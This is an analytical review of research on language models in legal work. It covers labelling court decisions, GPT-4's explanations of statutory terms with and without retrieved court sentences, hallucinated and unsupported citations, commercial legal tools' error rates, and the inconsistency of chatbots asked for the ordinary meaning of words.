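Savelka and Ashley measured the cost and accuracy of labelling sentences in batches, using ten of the veterans' decisions, which contain 1,175 sentences. Batches of 50 gave an F1 of 0.80 for $1.43, while single sentences gave 0.81 for $17.96, or 12.6 times as much. The prices match those of the older GPT-3.5. Most projects would accept the loss of one point, but the loss depends on the size of the batch. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that accepts the longest prompts did much worse than the ordinary one, and on emergency law it labelled nearly everything as preparedness. Savelka and Ashley think this was probably because each prompt contained too many items.

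### Labels as an index

Savelka and Ashley propose using the model's labels as an index. A lawyer could ask for every passage of reasoning in a thousand decisions, or every clause on liability insurance in a stack of contracts, and read the results. They write that lawyers "cannot delegate to machines the task of understanding legal documents", because of professional ethics, the limits on who may provide legal services and the danger of misleading advice.

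This is a sensible division of labour, but it protects against only one kind of error. A lawyer who reads what the index returns will notice an evidence sentence among the reasoning, but not the reasoning that the index left out. Recall therefore matters more than F1 for this use, and GPT-4's recall for the reasoning label was 0.63, so more than a third of the reasoning would be missing.

Savelka and Ashley also think GPT models could help at the start of a research project, before anyone knows which labels will be useful. A scholar could define each label in one sentence, run the model, inspect a few hundred results and improve the definitions. Where errors have serious consequences, they want an expert to keep checking the labels. The corrected labels could later be used to fine-tune a model.

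### Pre-labelling legal factors for students

Ashley has long worked on legal factors, which are typical patterns of fact that strengthen or weaken one side's case. With Morgan Gray and others, he and Savelka studied the factors that courts consider when police detain a driver on suspicion of carrying drugs. These include nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and smells that might mask drugs. In an earlier round, labelling 211 decisions took seven law students two months and cost several thousand dollars.

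Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, tried having a model suggest the labels. Two law students labelled 50 decisions without help and 50 with suggestions, half from GPT-4 and half from GPT-3.5. An expert provided reference labels for 60 of the 100. The table shows agreement with the expert as the share of sentences with the same label and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha.

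| Who labelled the sentences | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 80% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76% | 0.39 |
| Students without suggestions | 91.3% | 0.565 |
| Students with GPT-4's suggestions | 90.1% | 0.569 |
| Students with GPT-3.5's suggestions | 90.1% | 0.557 |

Around 90% of the sentences contain no factor, so answering "no factor" every time would be more accurate than GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. GPT-4 was more useful for finding sentences worth reading. It assigned some factor to 89% of the sentences in which the expert saw one, though it often chose the wrong factor or assigned one to a sentence that had none.

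GPT-4's suggestions neither improved nor worsened the students' labels for individual sentences. The students and the expert agreed more often on which factors a whole case contained when the students had the suggestions (0.79, against 0.73 without), but the two figures come from different cases, and the first from only a small number of them. The evidence for the main practical benefit, faster work, is anecdotal. The students reported that the suggestions sped them up, especially at the beginning, but nobody timed them.

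Gray and colleagues worried that the students would simply accept GPT-4's suggestions. They conclude that this did not happen, because the students chose GPT-4's label only 86% of the time. But the expert, who worked without suggestions, matched GPT-4 80% of the time, so the suggestions may have influenced the students somewhat. A more direct test would be to count how often the students accepted GPT-4's wrong labels.

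In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked for legal factors inside three small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 26 factors from trade-secret law, such as whether the owner took security measures. As a model reads a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to tell from those numbers whether a factor was present. It ranked passages with the factor above passages without it almost perfectly, for all 26 factors in all three models.

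The experiment does not establish that labelling errors arise because a model fails to use information it already has, though its results might suggest this. Another language model wrote the passages, which were two to four sentences long, and a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well. The models' numbers may therefore reflect typical wording more than the legal idea. In the smallest model, the best single signal for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". The difference matters in court, and Zhang and Ashley suggest testing whether models that confuse the two in their answers rely on the same signal for both.

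### Specialised models and labelled examples

Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against prompting in *Lawma*, for which they fine-tuned open models to annotate legal text. In the first version of the study, their model averaged 82% accuracy and GPT-4 62%. The later version covers 260 tasks and newer commercial models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still generally fell short of what legal work requires. *Lawma* reports that a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough for a small fine-tuned model to do better, and it recommends fine-tuning to researchers who have some labels.

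This agrees well with Savelka's 2023 figures and weakens the economic argument for prompting. Savelka and Ashley recommend that an expert check a few hundred of a model's labels anyway, and those checked labels would often be enough to train a better model. But the commercial models tested in *Lawma* are well behind those of late 2026. On explanatory value, GPT-5.4 has since outperformed the small models that Wang and Savelka fine-tuned, so the lead that fine-tuned models had in *Lawma* may no longer hold against the best prompted models.

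A prompt can also include labelled examples. In 2023, Savelka and Ashley expected this to help, and *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) supports them with tests outside law, in which examples alone gave a higher F1 than label names alone for every model and dataset. Prompting becomes more expensive and less accurate as the list of labels grows. In *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2026) avoid prompting. They turn documents and label descriptions into lists of numbers and give each new document the labels of its nearest neighbours. Adding a label then requires updating the index, but no retraining.

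In a March 2026 seminar talk, *Large Language Models and Empirical Legal Studies*, Savelka (2026) still warned that prompting is "NOT robust" to the wording of the prompt or to the choice and order of examples. The studies he cited date from 2021 to 2023 and used much older models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. His outline of a research project has changed more than his warnings, with the model now labeling the data and people hired for the project labeling a separate set to test it.

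Savelka ended the talk with two open questions: how to validate a pipeline that runs without people, and how to design one so that the people around it keep developing their expertise. The questions are connected because someone has to be good enough at the task to judge the model's labels. The two students in the drug-stop study labelled about 25 practice cases, with feedback, before they started the real work.

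## GPT-4 explaining statutory terms with and without court sentences

A lawyer who has found the best sentences about a term still has to read them and work out what they mean together. In a second study from June 2023, Savelka and Ashley, with Morgan Gray, Hannes Westermann and Huihui Xu, tested whether GPT-4 could write that summary. They imagined a website of statutes where clicking a term would show an explanation of how courts have used it.

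### Memory and retrieval augmentation

Savelka and colleagues had GPT-4 explain all 42 terms in their collection. It explained each term in about one sentence and in about ten, both with and without court sentences in the prompt, for a total of 168 explanations.

The prompt described GPT-4 as a legal assistant focused on statutory interpretation and included the term and the source provision. GPT-4 had to describe how courts had explained or used the term, summarize the overall patterns in the case law and identify the most relevant cases. The second version of the prompt also listed the sentences that annotators had labelled as high value, each with its case citation.

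Adding found text to a prompt in this way is called retrieval augmentation. Normally a search system picks passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). A model answering from memory may give a plausible wrong year for an obscure case, but it can copy the right one if the case record is in the prompt.

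The technique is meant to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes up a plausible statement or citation. Legal citations are especially prone to this because they follow a regular pattern of names, volume, page, court and year. A model that has learned the pattern can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist.

### What the annotators found

Two legal scholars compared the explanations in 84 pairs. Each pair had one explanation from memory and one written with court sentences, both of the same length and in random order. For each of five criteria, the annotator chose the better explanation or neither:

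- Factuality: does it accurately represent what the courts said?
- Clarity: is it understandable and well organised?
- Relevance: does it give pertinent information from case law?
- Information richness: is it thorough and nuanced?
- On-pointedness: does it stay focused on the term?

The annotators preferred the explanations GPT-4 wrote with court sentences on all five criteria, and more strongly for the long explanations. They sometimes preferred the explanations written without court sentences, most often for clarity and never for factuality.

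They also checked whether every cited case existed. Most of the citations that GPT-4 produced from memory were real, which surprised the team, but the annotators could not find some of the cases. Even when a case was real, what GPT-4 wrote about it was often made up, so a lawyer would have had to check every statement. When GPT-4 had the court sentences, the annotators found no invented or misrepresented cases.

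The paper's example is "navigation equipment", the term from the shipping provision. GPT-4's short explanation, apparently from memory, was that courts have generally read the term broadly, to include radar, electronic charts and automatic identification systems. Its long explanation was that the term has not been litigated extensively. The two explanations would give readers very different ideas of how much case law there is.

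The citations are suspicious too. Both explanations cite a 2008 case between the United States and a company called Evergreen, and both place it in volume 531, but of different series of law reports. The short explanation cites a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, and the long one cites a decision of a trial court in New York. These could be two real cases, but GPT-4 more likely mixed up at least one of them. Savelka and colleagues do not say what the annotators found when they looked.

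### Real cases that do not support the point

Even with the court sentences, GPT-4's explanations had problems. GPT-4 cited many state cases for terms in federal statutes. It once used a sentence from a dissenting opinion and once used one from a very old case that a court had since overturned. Some of the cases it cited discussed the right term under a different law.

All of these cases exist, and GPT-4 reported their contents accurately. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that such errors should still count as legal hallucinations. They propose judging whether each important claim has "legal warrant", meaning that its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it.

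In their example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day deadline, but the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days that cites the first part is wrong, even though its source is real and relevant.

The problems from 2023 fit this definition well:

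| Problem | Why the case does not support the explanation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State case, federal statute | A state court's reading does not bind the federal courts that apply the statute | The right jurisdiction |
| Dissenting opinion | The judge was disagreeing with the court's decision | The status of a court ruling |
| Overturned case | Courts no longer follow the ruling | Current law |
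| Same term, different law | The other law may define the term differently or have another purpose | Support for a claim about this statute |

A lawyer might still use some of these sources, though it is a mistake to present a dissent as the law. A state court's reasoning can persuade a federal judge, and Taranukhin and Shwartz accept good-faith arguments for changing the law if the answer presents them as arguments.

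GPT-4 had little chance of avoiding some of these mistakes. A case citation usually identifies the court, so GPT-4 could have noticed that a case came from a state court. But a citation does not show whether a sentence comes from a dissent or whether a later court overturned the case.

Savelka and colleagues blame these problems on the search component, but the sentences in this experiment were selected directly by their human labels for explanatory value. A dissent can explain a term very well, so even a perfect ranking by explanatory value could supply the same dissent. A working system would therefore also need information about each sentence's legal authority. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording the type of source, its date, the court's place in the hierarchy and how later courts treated the decision.

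The paper's example of a high-value sentence for "navigation equipment" describes a provision that requires tankers to have GPS receivers and two separate radar systems. This seems to be a different rule from the source provision, which lets the government specify equipment for vessels. The sentence is a good example of what the term can cover, but it would be wrong to present it as a court's reading of the source provision.

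Taranukhin and Shwartz ran only a small pilot of their own, in which they wrote 18 answers to six legal questions by hand and labelled 42 pairs of claims and sources. Many of the sources were real and relevant but did not fully support the claim. Since they designed the answers to have this problem, the pilot shows that the labels can distinguish it from a fake citation, but not how often it occurs in real systems.

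### Did court sentences eliminate hallucination?

Savelka and colleagues write that adding the sentences "appears to eliminate" hallucination, which is a strong claim for a test of 84 explanations. If each explanation had a 3.5% chance of containing an invented or misrepresented case, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 84. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the long and short explanations of a term used the same sentences.

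The conditions were also close to ideal, because the human labels served as a perfect search system. Even the best ranking models in later tests put some weaker sentences near the top. GPT-4 also usually had plenty of good material to summarise, with an average of 44 high-value sentences per term.

One term, "leadership role in an organization", had no useful court sentences, so GPT-4 had only its memory to work from, although the prompt still asked it to cite cases. A model is most likely to make something up in this situation. Savelka and colleagues do not report what GPT-4 wrote for this term, and one term would be too few to draw a conclusion from. A better test would include many terms with no useful sentences and count the responses that state that nothing was found.

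Both annotators were co-authors of the paper. They did not know the technical details of the two systems, and the random order gave some protection against bias. But GPT-4 copied the odd formatting of the citations in its prompt, which might have helped them recognise the explanations written with court sentences. Only one annotator judged each term, so we can't measure how often the two would have agreed. This is a bigger problem for judging whether an explanation is clear or nuanced than for judging whether a case exists, which anyone can check.

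Tests of commercial legal research tools better show what happens when a system has to find its own sources. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked retrieval-augmented tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on its own, but still did so in 17% to 33% of answers. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately.

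LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A working link shows that a case exists, but the reader still has to check whether the case supports the answer. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI gave the abortion-law standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. This is the same kind of error as the one involving an overturned case in Savelka and colleagues' study.

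The two results are compatible because GPT-4 had hand-picked sentences and a narrower task, and Savelka and colleagues counted overturned cases as a search problem instead of a hallucination. The commercial results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about current tools' error rates.

A model may not rely on the cases it cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this on several legal datasets and found a persistent gap between citing an authority and depending on it for the answer. The gap remained in a model trained specifically for legal reasoning. A correct citation may therefore reveal little about how the model reached its conclusion, although a lawyer can still check whether the case supports that conclusion.

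### Automating the whole process

Savelka and colleagues relied on people to choose the sentences and to judge the explanations. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, tried to automate both steps for 16 vague concepts in Chinese law. One is "dwelling". Chinese law treats theft from a dwelling more severely, so courts have had to decide, for example, whether a staff dormitory counts.

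Their system first finds judgments that cite the relevant article of the law and use the exact term in the court's reasoning. Qwen 2.5 72B keeps the judgments that discuss the concept in detail and extracts the reasons the concept did or did not apply. The model then writes an explanation with a general analysis, five cases on each side and advice on how judges should use their discretion.

Because the search requires a citation to the right article, it should mostly exclude uses of the same term under a different law. It is less effective against outdated law, because the judgments date from 1985 to 2021 and no step checks whether the law has changed since.

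To evaluate an explanation without human judges, Luo and colleagues gave it to a language model along with the facts of a new case and asked whether the concept applied. A better explanation should lead to more correct answers. The table shows the results when Qwen 2.5 72B also answered these questions. Each F1 score is an average that weights the 16 concepts equally.

| Explanation given to the model | Accuracy | F1 |
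|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.61 |
| Official interpretation by China's highest court | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| Written by legal experts | 72.1% | 0.65 |
| Written by Qwen from memory | 72.4% | 0.67 |
| Written by Qwen from court decisions | 75.0% | 0.71 |

Court decisions helped only a little. A model that always said "yes" would be right about 67% of the time. The example cases seem to be the most useful part of the explanations, since removing them reduced F1 the most, from 0.71 to 0.67.

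This test measures how useful an explanation is to a language model, which may differ from how useful it is to a lawyer. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked two legal experts to score the explanations out of 10. The explanations based on court decisions scored 7.18 for accuracy, those from memory 7.03, and those by human experts 7.68. The explanations based on court decisions scored higher than the human experts' for comprehensiveness (7.15 to 6.12) and had the highest average score overall. The two experts agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.42), so the small differences do not mean much.

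For one concept, the system went through 13,000 cases and found 332 useful ones for about $1.50. A human expert read fewer than 50 cases in about two hours and cost $20.

Luo and colleagues report no hallucinated cases, but they describe checking the citations for only one concept, "serious circumstances" in a law against facilitating prostitution. Those cases were real, but the explanation has a problem that a citation check would miss. It gives illegal profits of 50,000 yuan as one threshold for serious circumstances, yet describes a profit of just over 1,000 yuan as reaching a high level. That profit does not support the point, though the court may well have had other good reasons for its decision, such as the more than 100 incidents in the case.

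### Asking a model what words ordinarily mean

Some judges have instead used language models to look for the ordinary meaning of words, because US courts often interpret a legal text by asking how ordinary people would understand it. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline, and later of "physically restrained". He reasoned that models have learned from such a wide range of writing that they can usefully predict how people use words. In the second case he described them more cautiously, as a possible supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

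When someone asks a model for a term's ordinary meaning, the model's answer is the evidence, and checking it would require asking ordinary people. In Savelka and colleagues' study, the evidence is in the court decisions, so a reader can compare GPT-4's summary with them.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, used an earlier survey of more than 1,300 people about 138 insurance disputes, each of which depended on the meaning of a term. They gave the same disputes to 15 models and asked in nine different ways whether the insurance applied. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement.

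The models gave the same verdict all nine times in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 changed its verdict at least once in 133 of the 138 disputes. Some of this inconsistency is understandable, because the questions included double negatives that people also find hard. But even without the four most troublesome versions of the question, the verdicts all agreed only 33% of the time.

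GPT-4 matched people best on simple yes-or-no questions. With a cut-off chosen to fit the survey, its probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering that the insurance applied. It could also be badly wrong. In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

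Most of these models were small, and all are now old. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages because Newsom's argument was about the amount of text models learn from. They cite a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly consistent across different wordings but still did not match human judgments well. Consistency may therefore be easier to fix than the mismatch with human judgments.

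Other recent work is more favourable to the models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that they tended to align. But the models' answers varied less and leaned more towards governments and corporations. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) defends the use of models partly on the grounds that their uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers and judges can decide when to be sceptical. It criticises an earlier study for not reporting how often the final verdict changes. Purushothama and colleagues do report this, and found that GPT-4's verdict changed very often.

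### Which objections apply to summaries of case law

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) divide the case against using models to interpret legal texts into two objections, that the results are unreliable and that it is unclear whether they measure what they are supposed to.

The second objection mostly does not apply when GPT-4 summarizes court decisions it has been given. If the question is what courts have said about "navigation equipment", it does not matter whether GPT-4 understands the term as an ordinary person would. The objection has more force when GPT-4 writes without supplied decisions, because the reader cannot tell which statements come from court decisions.

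Reliability is still a concern. GPT-4 gave conflicting accounts of the case law on "navigation equipment" in response to requests that differed mainly in the length of the answer. Giving it court sentences should make such conflicts less likely. But Savelka and colleagues generated only one explanation of each length per term, with a setting that allows some randomness, so they could not tell how much a second attempt would have differed. Purushothama and colleagues point out that Luo and colleagues did not test different wordings of their prompts either.

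Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, raise the concern that when a term has several legitimate meanings, a model often chooses one and presents it as the answer. This concern would remain even if models were perfectly reliable. "Landscaping" could mean improving how land looks or changing it for practical use. A judge would normally compare these readings and give reasons for choosing one, while a chatbot that just answers "yes" leaves out the disagreement that the case is about.

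Savelka and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the overall patterns in the case law, which could encourage it to leave out a minority view. Their annotators considered perspectives and nuance as part of information richness, but the paper does not report how often explanations mentioned that courts disagreed. Luo and colleagues require examples on both sides, which helps, but these do not necessarily reveal a disagreement about meaning, because two courts can agree on what a term means and still reach opposite results.

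Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each. For case law, a model could group the court sentences by interpretation and cite the cases for each group. A lawyer for the owner of the two restaurants would see that some decisions found a joint profit motive insufficient and that the Fifth Circuit accepted one.
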